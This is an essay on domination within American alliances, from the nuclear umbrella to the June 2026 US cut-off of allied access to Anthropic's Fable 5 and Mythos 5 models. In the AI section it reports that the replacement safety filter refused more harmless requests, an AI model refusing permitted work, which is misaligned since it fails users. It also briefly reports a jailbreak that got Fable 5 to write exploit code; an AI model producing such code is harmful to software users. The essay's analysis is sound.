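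Something other than American protection may explain part of this. Lake acknowledges in a footnote that his estimates usually stop being statistically significant once he controls for region. He attributes this to hierarchy clustering by region, which makes the two effects hard to separate. But Latin American countries might also spend little because few of them face a dangerous neighbour. New Zealand even cut its defence spending after it lost its American guarantee.

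Even if protection saves allies money, that does not show that they consented to American authority. Lake infers that a government regards American influence as legitimate if it hosts American troops for decades and does not look for other partners, but such a government may just have no better choice.

Panama topped Lake's index six years after American troops invaded it in December 1989 and removed its ruler, Manuel Noriega. Lake's own theory allows a dominant state to threaten force against neighbours who enjoy the order it provides without accepting its rule. The index therefore measures how exposed a country is to American influence, however that influence began.

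Williams also found that countries higher on the scale started fewer military disputes. The predicted chance of starting one in a given year fell from about 8 per cent at the bottom to less than 1 per cent at the top. Such countries may have felt safer, or Washington may have held them back, so the finding doesn't settle whether the United States dominated them. Lake observes that American troops in South Korea both deterred the North and restrained the South.

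### A power of attorney

In a 2013 article, *Beyond Consent and Coercion*, Lanoszka argues against sorting hierarchies by how much consent or coercion they contain, because consent and coercion are hard to tell apart when one state is much stronger than the other. Hauber's memorandum in Bonn, which needed no American threat, is a good example. Lanoszka proposes asking instead whether the stronger state dominates the weaker one, in the republican sense of being able to interfere in its affairs at will.

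Lanoszka compares a hierarchy without domination to a power of attorney. A client who grants one gives his lawyer real authority over his affairs, such as the power to sell his house or sign contracts for him. But he decides which matters she may handle, she has to act for his purposes, and he can cancel the arrangement. Similarly, a weaker state can let a stronger one make some of its decisions and remain free as long as it can take the authority back, which Lanoszka tests in practice by whether it can leave peacefully.

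NATO and the Soviet bloc responded very differently when members defied the leading power. On 1 November 1956 Hungary's prime minister, Imre Nagy, announced that his country was leaving the Warsaw Pact. Soviet forces attacked Budapest three days later and installed another government, which had Nagy hanged in 1958. In 1968 Soviet-led troops invaded Czechoslovakia for reforming its communist system, although it had not tried to leave the pact. When de Gaulle ordered American forces out of France in 1966, they left, and France kept the alliance's protection.

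The contrast between the two blocs is real, but the United States was not equally tolerant everywhere. In 1965 it sent troops into the Dominican Republic, a treaty ally, to keep the left from power, and in 1989 it invaded Panama, another treaty ally. In Italy, the CIA secretly financed anti-communist parties for years after 1948. Since the Communists never won a national election, nobody knows whether Washington would have let a Communist government take Italy out of NATO. On the Soviet side, Albania left the Warsaw Pact in 1968 without being invaded, but it bordered no other member. Whether a country could leave peacefully depended partly on which country it was and where it was located.

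For many American allies, the danger in leaving comes from a third country rather than the United States. In September 1991 the Philippine Senate rejected a treaty that would have kept the American navy at Subic Bay. The Americans left the following year, and the two countries' defence treaty stayed in force. By Lanoszka's test, the Philippines was free. In 1995 it discovered that China had occupied Mischief Reef, which the Philippines claims, and in 2014 it agreed to let American forces use its bases again. The American departure may not have caused the Chinese move, but Filipinos had learned that having China nearby made the right to leave less valuable.

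Wood (2015), in *Republican International Relations*, explains why a right to leave may not be enough to prevent domination. Immanuel Kant proposed a league of states that any member could join or quit and that had no power to coerce its members. Wood argues that even if every state in the league behaved perfectly, the weak would still depend on the strong continuing to choose to behave well. His objection also applies to a defence pact, because the protector is free to leave too. Similarly, the right to dismiss a lawyer doesn't help a client whose lawyer quits on the morning of the trial, which is why many courts require lawyers to get permission before withdrawing.

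No court does this for allies. The closest equivalent is an American law of December 2023 that bars a president from withdrawing from NATO without an act of Congress or a two-thirds vote in the Senate. The law makes formal withdrawal harder, but it cannot force a president to defend an ally.

Wood also holds that an agreement is free only if the weaker side had a tolerable alternative to signing it. Suppose, for illustration, that an ally values American protection at 100 and its best alternative at 30. Washington can then demand concessions worth almost 70 before the ally would do better to leave. If the alternative improves to 60, because France offers some protection or the ally builds up its own army, the most Washington can demand falls to 40.

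The right to leave therefore protects allies to very different degrees. New Zealand could refuse an American ship because it would have been nearly as well off outside the alliance. South Korea had a poor alternative in 1975, and Washington made it worse by blocking the French plant. An American ally is better off than Hungary was in 1956 because its protector will not invade to keep it in the alliance. But the protector can still use the danger an ally would face alone to set the terms.

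Wood concludes that only a global state could end domination between countries. He argues that republicanism implies this but does not set out to defend the theory, and some readers will take the conclusion as a reason to reject it. Pettit thinks that a world of separate states could come much closer to the ideal than Wood allows.

### Talking straight to Washington

Pettit (2016), in *The Globalized Republican Ideal*, extends his theory of freedom from persons to peoples. A free person needs protection in a set of basic liberties, such as speech and choice of work, that everyone can exercise at the same time, but she does not need to be able to do whatever she likes. Pettit argues that a free people likewise needs protection in a set of "sovereign liberties" that every people can exercise together. These exclude attacking others, bullying them economically and using up shared resources such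 as fish stocks. Pettit expects states to settle the exact list through long argument and compromise.

He cares about the freedom of states because it affects their citizens. If an outside power can stop a government from adopting certain policies, voters do not fully control that government, however fair their elections are. A limit that the state itself has endorsed, for example by signing a treaty, is different.

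Building nuclear weapons may not be a sovereign liberty. If almost two hundred states built them, the world would probably be much more dangerous for every state, so it seems to fail Pettit's condition. Washington could then argue that it took nothing Park was entitled to. But by the same reasoning, the United States is not entitled to its own bombs. Defending one's territory surely is a sovereign liberty, and an ally that needs a foreign president's help to do so does not hold that liberty securely.

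Pettit proposes a "straight-talk" test for how much protection is enough. A people is free in relation to other peoples if its representatives can speak frankly to theirs. Representatives may bargain hard and keep their strategy to themselves, but none should have to adopt "the mealy-mouthed tones of the supplicant", and none should be entitled to sound like a master.

Allied leaders have often spoken frankly. De Gaulle told Kennedy in person that he doubted the American promise, and Schmidt publicly complained about American arms talks. In January 2026, when the Trump administration was demanding Greenland, Danish prime minister Mette Frederiksen said that an American attack on a NATO member would end the alliance.

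Many allied leaders also act like supplicants. In June 2025 Trump published a private message from Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, congratulating him on bombing Iran and promising that higher European defence spending would be his win. Lee's government did not protest when Trump cut short the two countries' joint exercise.

A leader's manner is poor evidence of domination, though. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a New York University colloquium, stresses that what matters is whether someone has good reason for fear or deference because of another's power to interfere. Whether people grovel or speak out may depend on how timid or brave they are, not on whether they have such a reason. De Gaulle was unusually proud, and France had tested a nuclear bomb the year before. Lee may have kept quiet because he wanted talks with North Korea.

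A better test is how much an ally could expect to suffer for being frank. France passes, because it suffered little in 1966, when the Americans had to defend West Germany anyway. West Germany mostly passed, as it argued over the Non-Proliferation Treaty for years without losing its protection. South Korea has more reason for caution and now fails at least in part, since Trump cited its refusal to help with Iran when he cut the exercise.

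Japan's denials about American warships were a different kind of failure, because its ministers misled their own voters rather than the Americans. Pettit worries that a foreign power will weaken citizens' control over their government, and in this case Japan's own government helped to weaken it.

His 2026 paper also distinguishes domination from what the philosopher Niko Kolodny calls subordination. For Kolodny, the evil is ranking below another person. This inferiority must show in how the two behave or feel towards each other, for instance when one uses his greater power or the other submits to it. Only individual human beings can be subordinated in this sense, so Lake's "subordinate states" are not examples of it. Domination requires only that one side has the power to interfere and knows it, even if the other side does not. Both groups and individuals can dominate people.

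Governments easily confuse complaints about rank with complaints about power. Poles who resented being second-class members of NATO were objecting to their rank. A NATO seat, a state visit or a politer president can ease that resentment without reducing American power. A president who insults allies may have no more power over them than his courteous predecessors had, though he makes people notice that power. Kolodny adds, and Lanoszka agrees, that a relation of unequal power is less objectionable when the weaker person can readily escape it.

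### The general with the hidden missiles

The view that the mere ability to interfere makes others unfree may have implausible implications when applied to nuclear weapons. The philosopher Gerald Gaus made this objection in 2003 with an invented story, which Bryan (2021) quotes in *Freedom as non-domination, robustness, and distant threats*. In the story, a former Soviet general in Ukraine keeps some nuclear missiles in working order through the 1990s as a hobby. He never fires them, and Gaus has never heard of him. Gaus accepts that he was less safe than he thought, but it seems absurd to him that he was also less free, and that his freedom increased when the general gave the missiles up.

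The American president has far more missiles than the general, and they can reach Zurich and Buenos Aires as well as Tokyo and Berlin. If being able to strike a country amounts to dominating it, then the United States, Russia and China each dominate everyone on earth, and an ally is no less free than a neutral country.

One republican answer to Gaus, from Frank Lovett and Christopher McCammon, is that domination needs a social relationship in which people take account of one another's likely behaviour. Gaus has no such relationship with the general, so the general does not dominate him. Bryan rejects this defence because people can be under the power of someone who manipulates them without their knowledge. Even if the defence worked, it would not apply to an American president, because allied governments think about his likely behaviour all the time.

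Pettit distinguishes between power that someone already has and power that someone might acquire, and only the first counts as domination. An employer who could fire you for your politics dominates you now, however unlikely he is to do it. Strangers who could in theory band together against you do not dominate you, because they have not formed a group that can act and knows it can. Without this distinction, domination would be everywhere. But the general already has his missiles and knows it, so on this account he still seems to dominate the people within range.

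Bryan accepts that conclusion. He argues that a private person with a nuclear arsenal is a sign that weapons controls, law enforcement or missile defences have failed and need repair. His answer is consistent, but it makes the charge of domination less alarming. If people who have never noticed the general are dominated, how much that matters depends on what kind of domination it is and what would reduce it.

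Joining an American alliance does not give the president any new ability to bomb the country that joins, and leaving does not take that ability away, which is a practical part of the answer to Gaus. But the alliance does help protect the country from others' missiles. Wood says that a state escapes domination when anyone who interferes with it can be sure of a penalty, and an umbrella threatens Russia or North Korea with a very large one. The threat is far from certain to be carried out, so the protection is incomplete. Still, an alliance can increase the protector's influence over an ally while reducing an enemy's domination of it, and a country such as Poland joins for that protection.

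### Harming an ally and withholding help

Washington can harm its allies in ways unrelated to the umbrella. It refused to support the pound during the Suez crisis. In January 2026 Trump threatened eight European allies with tariffs because they opposed his plan to acquire Greenland, and dropped the threat within a week. Any country that trades heavily with the United States is exposed to such pressure. The umbrella mainly gives Washington the additional power to withhold help.

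Refusing to lend a neighbour your ladder usually seems less serious than harming him, but withholding help can leave someone much worse off than if you had never met. Suppose you persuaded him to sell his own ladder because he could always use yours, and then took yours away while he was on the roof. You would only be withholding a ladder, but he would be stranded because he had relied on you.

Suppose someone lends you a ladder only if you vote the way he wants. Pettit counts such a condition as interference. One of his examples is an international agency that threatens to withhold assistance from a state unless it adopts the agency's preferred policy. Pettit also recommends that states give aid jointly, because a people that relies on one benefactor may come to depend on its goodwill and so be dominated by it. NATO has 32 members, but most of them rely chiefly on the United States for nuclear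 protection.

A protector's power to withhold help becomes a power to dominate when the ally needs the help badly and cannot replace it in time. The domination is worse if the protector encouraged the dependence, and worse still if it uses the dependence to control decisions unrelated to the help.

South Korea came closest to meeting all these conditions. Its capital was within range of enemy artillery, and when it tried to build a nuclear weapon, the United States stopped it. West Germany kept most of its nuclear industry and was too important for the United States to abandon. France could build its own nuclear weapons, so an American threat to withhold protection could not have been decisive.

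A protector can ask for something in return without dominating its ally. McNamara told Bonn that the troops might leave unless West Germany made its offset payments, which helped cover the cost of those troops. The demand was heavy-handed, but a price for protection is part of any bargain. Trump's complaint about Iran looks more like domination, as with the neighbour who wants your vote, because it linked South Korea's protection to a distant war that the defence treaty did not oblige Seoul to join.

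A president can withdraw his promise of protection much faster than an ally can build a nuclear force, and in the meantime the ally has little choice but to please him. With ten years' notice, the ally could arm itself or find another protector, so the threat of withdrawal would give the president less power over it.

### From accepted to acceptable

The allies' acceptance of the umbrella is evidence that they prefer it to what they think they would otherwise get. But for several reasons, their acceptance does not settle whether its terms are fair.

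The allies chose under threat, but the threat came from the Soviet Union or North Korea. The United States was therefore more like a rescuer who comes across a sinking ship than like a robber. The captain of the sinking ship truly wants to be rescued and may agree to any price. Maritime law lets a court set aside a rescue agreement if the terms are unfair, even though the rescuer did not cause the storm. Although the captain's consent justifies the rescue, it does not justify every price. American terms were usually mild by this standard. The allies kept their own governments and laws, and many became rich.

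Secrecy further weakens the evidence that voters consent to these alliances. Japanese voters' support for the umbrella did not extend to port calls by American ships carrying nuclear weapons, because their ministers denied that these visits took place. European governments still do not tell voters how many American nuclear bombs they host.

Long dependence can also change what people want. An ally that has relied on American planning, intelligence and weapons for seventy years may have few officers or officials who know how to do without them. Its leaders will sincerely describe independence as unrealistic, and they may be right, partly because of choices their predecessors made when the umbrella looked permanent. The low defence spending in Lake's and Narang's work may be a sign of this dependence as well as a benefit of protection.

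Finally, a government may accept the umbrella as the lesser evil, as many Asian governments do because they see no better way to deter China. This is a good reason to stay in an alliance, but no reason to think that the protector deserves its position or may use it as it likes.

Defenders of the alliances can fairly reply that the allies kept choosing the umbrella long after the fear of the early Cold War. Elected governments of left and right renewed it for decades while other policies were openly on offer. Since 1969 any member has been able to leave NATO on a year's notice, and none has. In 1983 the British Labour Party campaigned for a non-nuclear defence policy and against new American missiles, and lost heavily. Finland and Sweden had been outside NATO since its founding, so they knew the alternative from experience when they joined. Explaining away all of these choices as fear or habit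 would be condescending.

Spain is the clearest case. It had joined NATO in 1982, and in March 1986 its government asked voters whether to stay. The ballot paper listed three conditions for staying: Spain would remain outside the integrated military command, allow no nuclear weapons on its territory and reduce the American military presence. About 57 per cent of those who chose yes or no voted to stay. Spain was much further from the enemy than West Germany was, and its voters had a real chance to reject membership.

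This reply shows that membership was a reasonable choice for many countries, and that their acceptance was more than resignation. It is weaker for countries that had no free elections at the time. South Korea was a dictatorship until 1987, so Park and Chun made its most important nuclear concessions without the voters' consent. Portugal was also a dictatorship when it helped found NATO. Even in democracies, an alliance alone rarely decides an election. Labour lost in 1983 for many reasons, including a split in the party and Britain's victory in the Falklands.

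Voters also renewed the bargain on the terms they knew, and a protector or their own government can change those terms later. Spain joined NATO's integrated military command in 1999 after a vote in parliament but without a second referendum. Spaniards could vote out the leaders who made that change, but allied voters have no such remedy when an American president asks for more.

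## June 2026: allies lose access to American AI models

In June 2026 American allies lost access to Anthropic's two newest AI models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, three days after their release. The US government barred foreigners from using them, and Anthropic, an American company, then shut them off for everyone. Mythos 5 was better than nearly all human experts at finding the software flaws that hackers exploit, so allied governments wanted it to defend their own networks.

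### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic announced an earlier version, Claude Mythos Preview, in April 2026 but did not sell it to the public, because a model that can find flaws in a hospital's software is as useful to thieves as to the hospital. Instead, it gave the model to about 50 organisations, in a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. By early June these partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

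Britain was among the few countries whose officials could test the model early. The European Union had more trouble. TeckNexus' *Anthropic Mythos Model* reports that the White House controlled access outside the United States, and that the European Commission, the EU's executive, would need American permission. Anthropic's rival OpenAI gave the Commission access to its own new model, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*. A Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the EU would ensure it got access to Mythos, if needed, once its AI Office gained enforcement powers in August. Those powers apply to companies, so they would help little if the US government forbade a company to comply.

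In late May, Commission officials planned a trip to San Francisco to ask Anthropic for access to its Mythos model (Bloomberg's *EU Braces for Talks With Anthropic on Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026)). Days later the company agreed to give access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which would be the first EU body to use the model (Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Give Mythos to First EU Body Ahead of Wider Release* (2026)). On 2 June Anthropic extended Glasswing to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, provided each met its security requirements.

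On the same day, President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026). It told officials to design a voluntary scheme under which developers would show the government their most powerful models up to 30 days before giving them to other "trusted partners". Developers and officials would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would use classified tests to decide which models the scheme covered. The order does not mention allies, and it states that the scheme does not authorise compulsory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

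### The order of 12 June

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same model, on 9 June. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards that blocked requests for dangerous cyber work. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small number of Glasswing partners could use it.

At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. Until further notice, the company needed a licence before supplying either model "to any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the letter as quoted in NewsTimes' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). A British engineer on a temporary visa in California counted as a foreign person, as did some of Anthropic's own staff.

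The order took effect at once, and Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers within hours. American users lost access too, although the government had aimed the order only at foreigners. Anthropic's older models kept working, as the company told customers that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

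The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026) lists ENISA and NATO among the European users who lost access without notice or a date for its return. ENISA had probably not started using Mythos, since Anthropic had offered it access only days earlier and the Commission was still asking for access in July. Few organisations can have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days either, so the immediate harm to allies was probably small.

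### The government's reason

Researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic, had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards (a jailbreak). They got the model to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code showing how to exploit the flaw. David Sacks, formerly the White House's chief adviser on AI, said the government had asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only after the company refused. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) presents both Sacks's account and Anthropic's.

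The government had good reason to worry. Only the safeguards kept the public from using abilities that Anthropic itself thought too dangerous to release widely. The company had said that no safeguard was perfect and that someone would probably find a much broader jailbreak eventually. An official who learned that someone had bypassed the safeguards on a model available to hundreds of millions of people could reasonably want the model offline before anyone knew how serious the bypass was.

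The bypass seems to have been minor. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that every other model the company tested could write the same exploit code, including its small, older models and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, removing Fable 5 took nothing from attackers that they could not get elsewhere. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. The company also says that the Commerce Department's own testing centre examined the safeguards from before and after the dispute and agreed that both were extremely strong.

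The government has published no analysis that would settle the matter. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, defended the order before a House committee in July. He said it rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks of the model's spread and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global (2026)).

Restricting foreigners was also an odd response to a jailbreak, which would work equally well for an American criminal, but it makes more sense if officials feared a foreign government. The news site Semafor reported that suspected Chinese access had prompted the restrictions, according to the aggregator Feedbagel's *Trump administration blocks allies from accessing Anthropic's advanced AI model Mythos*. That would explain why the US government wanted to control who abroad could use the models, but not why it applied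 the same rule to Britain as to China. More than 100 American and allied security experts asked the government to lift the order (German Marshall Fund's *Frontier AI and Cybersecurity*). They objected that it was hampering people who used the models for defence (Cybersecurity News, 2026).

Officials were evidently worried about the new models in general, even if bad relations with Anthropic made them quicker to give it an order rather than a request. Some suspected a vendetta because the Pentagon had labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk earlier in the year, the two were still in court, and Defense Secretary Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. But the government also asked OpenAI, which had no such quarrel with the Pentagon, to limit the first release of its GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners.

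### Allies ask for an exemption

The British prime minister, Keir Starmer, spent the weekend trying to get British users exempted. The White House reportedly answered that there was "zero chance" (The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban*). An American official called an exemption for any country "completely illogical", in a *New York Post* report reproduced by Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won't let G7 access Anthropic's most advanced AI models* (2026). One practical reason to refuse was that Anthropic could not tell a Briton from anyone else online, so a Chinese spy might have got in through a British account.

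The leaders of the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, were meeting that week in Évian, France. Macron told reporters that he had pleaded forcefully with the Americans not to keep the best AI to themselves. Newsday (2026) reports that he welcomed Washington's recognition that such models could be dangerous, but called its response "strictly nationalist". He warned that American AI companies could lose value if their government switched off access like a light. He also said that France would spend more on its own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

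Macron hoped the most advanced models could be released abroad through "trusted partners", and he discussed the idea with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump's Ban on Anthropic's AI Models* (2026)). The leaders reached no agreement on it. Amodei also met Trump, who said afterwards that he no longer saw the company as a national security threat. The Commission opened talks with the White House because Anthropic could no longer give it the model.

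On 26 June Lutnick sent a second letter. It let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 without a licence to organisations on an attached list, their foreign employees and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) notes that all the organisations on the list were American.

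This makes the earlier refusal harder to defend. A list of named organisations avoids the problem of checking nationality, and Lutnick could have put a British or EU agency on it. American and allied customers had been equally cut off until then, but for the next few days American companies could use Mythos 5 to repair their software while their allied counterparts could not.

Lutnick lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

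| Date in 2026 | Who could use Fable 5 | Who could use Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | The public, worldwide | Selected Glasswing partners |
| 12 June | No customers | No customers |
| 26 June | No customers | Listed American organisations |
| 1 July | The public, worldwide | American organisations, with foreign partners to follow |
| 10 September | The public, worldwide | ENISA as well |

Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. The company also promised the US government earlier access to new models, quick reports of serious jailbreaks, and staff and computing power for joint research. Lutnick cited commitments of this kind in his letter lifting the controls. The allies regained access through a bargain between the US government and Anthropic, in which they took no part and had nothing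 to offer.

### A letter instead of a rule

Lutnick had used an "is-informed" letter. Export law allows the Bureau of Industry and Security to tell one company, in private, that it now needs a licence for certain exports. The requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation a new regulation would normally need. The bureau had previously used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

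The letter relied on two legal provisions. One allows temporary controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The other allows a licence requirement where an export might reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, finds no precedent for using these provisions against every foreigner.

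Treating the use of an online model as an export was also new. When a user in Berlin types a question into Fable 5, Anthropic's computers run the model and send back an answer. The weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, stay on those computers. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau had advised that using software remotely was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote use under export law, which implies that most members thought the law did not yet cover it.

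The government could respond with two arguments. Some of a model's answers, such as working attack code, might count as controlled technology. A foreign company could also ask a model huge numbers of questions and use the answers to train a copy (distillation). Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that either argument would succeed. The bureau's rules do not treat potential access alone as a release of technology, and Lutnick's letter restricted the models themselves rather than particular answers. Rozenshtein calls the legal framework plausible, but he too finds it far from clear that remote use is an export.

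An American legal-technology company with employees in Canada sued on 23 June to have the order struck down. Allied governments had no comparable way to object. The letter went only to Anthropic, so they received no warning, and Lutnick had published no criteria under which they could qualify for an exemption. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) add in *Sovereign by necessity?* that businesses and government users in allied countries had no remedy under their contracts.

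The ordinary licensing process might have given allies at least indirect influence, because the State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, and State and Defense also manage America's alliances. Kessler told Congress that an is-informed letter does not need their formal approval, and that other departments had not reviewed this one.

*Gatekeeping the Frontier*, published by the London defence research institute RUSI, contrasts the American approach with the EU's. European regulators can also demand access to a company's models, but a published law sets out their powers. The June executive order bases early government access on a classified threshold.

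The United States had briefly ranked its partners publicly. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which controlled exports of advanced chips and the weights of the most powerful closed models. Eighteen allies and partners could obtain the chips almost freely, most other countries faced limits, and adversaries such as China were shut out. The ranking did not match the nuclear umbrella, since the top group included Ireland, Taiwan and New Zealand but not Poland or the Baltic states. In May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule, saying it stifled American innovation.

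The diffusion rule would not have prevented the events of June 2026, because it did not cover the use of models online. Each country did at least know its status under the rule. But the eighteen favoured allies had no more control over it than other countries did, and they lost their status because a new president disliked the rule.

No treaty had promised anyone access to Fable 5 or Mythos 5, so the United States did not break a defence guarantee. The episode is therefore weak evidence of how Washington would behave if it had formally promised to protect an ally with AI. It is much stronger evidence of how quickly allies can lose access, which took an afternoon in June. Woodward and Rogoyski describe access to such models as a privilege that the producing country can withdraw in days without regard to alliances.

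### NATO's silence and plans for home-grown models

NATO's leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July, a week after the controls ended. Before the summit, The Next Web's *US control of frontier AI hangs over NATO's Ankara summit* reported that an official expected AI and cyber security to get only brief mentions in the closing statement. Heli Tiirmaa-Klaar, who once led NATO's cyber policy, said that allies avoid formally discussing subjects they disagree on, and expected them to talk informally instead. The State Department's cyber bureau was not sending anyone. Senator Jeanne Shaheen said she would go partly to reassure allies that the United States would not "alienate them" over access to AI.

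Politicians and companies spoke more openly than NATO did about reducing their dependence. French leaders urged their government to give more support to Mistral, the EU's main developer of large models. In *Dependence Day?* (2026), the French AI and Digital Council, an official advisory body, called the cut-off a significant step towards making such cut-offs normal. In Britain, a group including the defence companies BAE Systems, Babcock and Thales UK said it would design the country's first "fully sovereign frontier AI model". Lawfare reports that the Japanese company Sakana advertised a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

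The cut-off caused only part of this. The Commission had announced a package of measures for European technology before 12 June, and a company selling an alternative to American AI would stress the risks of relying on it anyway. But the order strengthened the case for these plans, because advocates of European AI could now cite a real instance of Washington cutting off an ally instead of a hypothetical one.

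Most countries would still find it very hard to replace American models with equally good ones. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the cost of training the leading models grows by 2 to 3.5 times every year. Even at the lower rate, a country would have to spend 32 times as much after five years to keep up. The United States and China control about 90 per cent of the computing power used for such models. Woodward and Rogoyski conclude that most states could control how they run and use AI, but could not train models at the leaders' pace. A British or French model might therefore protect its users from a complete cut-off but still be worse than the best American one.

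Europeans also moved closer to the United States while the controls were in force. In late June the EU and several European governments joined Pax Silica, an American-led effort to secure supplies for the AI industry, including critical minerals. In Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026), A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, said governments' attitude was to work with American technology where they could and "build around what we can't".

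### Access since July

Allies waited longer to regain access to Mythos 5 than to Fable 5. On 1 July Regnier said that the Commission looked forward to more talks with Anthropic and could use GPT-5.5-Cyber, an OpenAI model for security work, in the meantime. In September the Commission confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5 and would test its abilities and defences (The News International's *EU cybersecurity agency granted access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 model for testing* (2026)). Anthropic had first agreed to admit the agency to Glasswing more than three months earlier.

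OpenAI took a similarly gradual approach with GPT-6 Astra, which it rated "Critical" for cyber risk. In early September it offered the model first to selected organisations, with broader paid access to follow (AsiaAI.FYI's *OpenAI's Astra Model Shifts Japan's AI Policy* (2026)). According to the same article, the rating pushed Japan towards developing its own AI safeguards. Foreign customers can thus expect to get the newest models eventually, but those most useful for cyber defence may arrive late.

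Accounts differ on how far the US government now chooses the first users of new models. *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026), a CNBC report from July, cites two people familiar with the matter who said that officials had begun to decide which companies could have new models, a choice Anthropic and OpenAI had previously made. A White House official replied that the government does not approve private companies' releases. Both accounts could be true if companies submit their lists of first users voluntarily and change them when officials object.

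Companies have a strong incentive to cooperate. Kessler told the House committee that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the route in the executive order. In June, Rozenshtein had urged Congress to pass a law setting standards and a process for such restrictions. Congress had not done so by early December 2026, and the Commerce Department can still withdraw access when it sees fit. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, told Axios that partner countries should help design the controls, "rather than having something that gets imposed".

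## Proposals to guarantee allies protection or access in AI

After losing access to American models in June 2026, allied governments had reason to want a firmer commitment than goodwill. People sometimes call such a commitment an AI umbrella, but the phrase has no settled meaning. It could mean that the leading state uses its AI to defend an ally, for instance by finding flaws in the ally's power grid software before an attacker does. It could mean that the ally is assured access to the best models. Or it could mean that the leading state promises not to use its AI against the ally.

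A country could have one of these without the others. In June 2026 Britain had no reason to fear an American cyberattack, yet British users lost access to Fable 5. A country could also buy every model on the American market and still be vulnerable to weapons that the United States had designed with better models it kept for itself.

### Defence by a small coalition

*Defense Against the AI Dark Arts* (Zelikow, Cuéllar and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to proposing defence. It calls for a small group of governments to study what hostile states could do with the most advanced AI and to prepare countermeasures. Some of the work would be dangerous. Much as vaccine researchers handle live pathogens, the coalition would train models to be capable of harm so that it could learn how to stop them and how to recognise when an enemy is doing the same.

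The coalition would grow out of the partnership between the American and British AI safety institutes, which had begun testing companies' models before release. Other members would join on their merits, and Zelikow and colleagues would not automatically admit even Canada, Australia and New Zealand, which already share signals intelligence with the United States and Britain. They compare choosing members to the arguments over sharing nuclear knowledge between 1942 and 1963, when France and West Germany were the hardest cases after Britain.

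The coalition would advise governments and leave regulation to each of them. It would rely on private companies, most of them American, for the most advanced models, so the US government could still cut off the supply. Members would receive warnings and countermeasures, but no promise that anyone would defend them. Countries outside the coalition would get mainly guidance and technical standards.

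### A joint project modelled on the F-35

In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), Haydn Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposes giving allies access to frontier AI by making them partners in building the models. The United States, its allies and the leading companies would jointly order the next generation of AI chips, build a very large data centre and train a frontier model there. If the pilot went well, they would build bigger data centres and eventually absorb the private projects.

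People often call this idea a "CERN for AI", after the physics laboratory near Geneva. Belfield thinks the Joint Strike Fighter programme, which developed the F-35, is a better comparison, because CERN brings rivals together over research with little military use. Allies joined the F-35 programme in three tiers, which reflected how much each country paid, how much technology it received, which subcontracts its companies could bid for and how soon it got its aircraft.

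Belfield expects the American government to make the final decision after notifying or consulting its partners. He considers consensus and several kinds of voting, but he thinks they risk gridlock or leaving the United States outvoted. The computers would be in the United States, under American guard.

Partners could use the finished model online, or licensed organisations in each country could hold copies of its weights, with inspectors making sure that nobody passed them on or trained the model to do dangerous things. The choice matters a great deal to an ally because the Commerce Department can cut off an online model in an afternoon, while a copy in Munich would probably keep working until a newer model made it obsolete.

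The allies' main safeguard would be their freedom to leave. Belfield argues that the United States would have to keep most of its partners content, because they could withdraw their money and expertise. They also control parts of the supply chain that the United States needs, including the Dutch company ASML, which makes the machines for producing advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan, which makes the chips. He thinks the allies might start a rival project, though he doubts that Japan or South Korea would risk losing American protection against China to do so.

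A partner's departure would do the most harm while the project was still being built. Once the model worked, a partner that left would lose access, while Washington might lose little. As Belfield notes, Britain and Canada gave research and scientists to the American atomic bomb project, and the United States shut them out after the war. The United States also expelled Turkey from the F-35 programme in 2019 for buying a Russian air-defence system, even though Turkey had helped pay for the aircraft and made parts for it.

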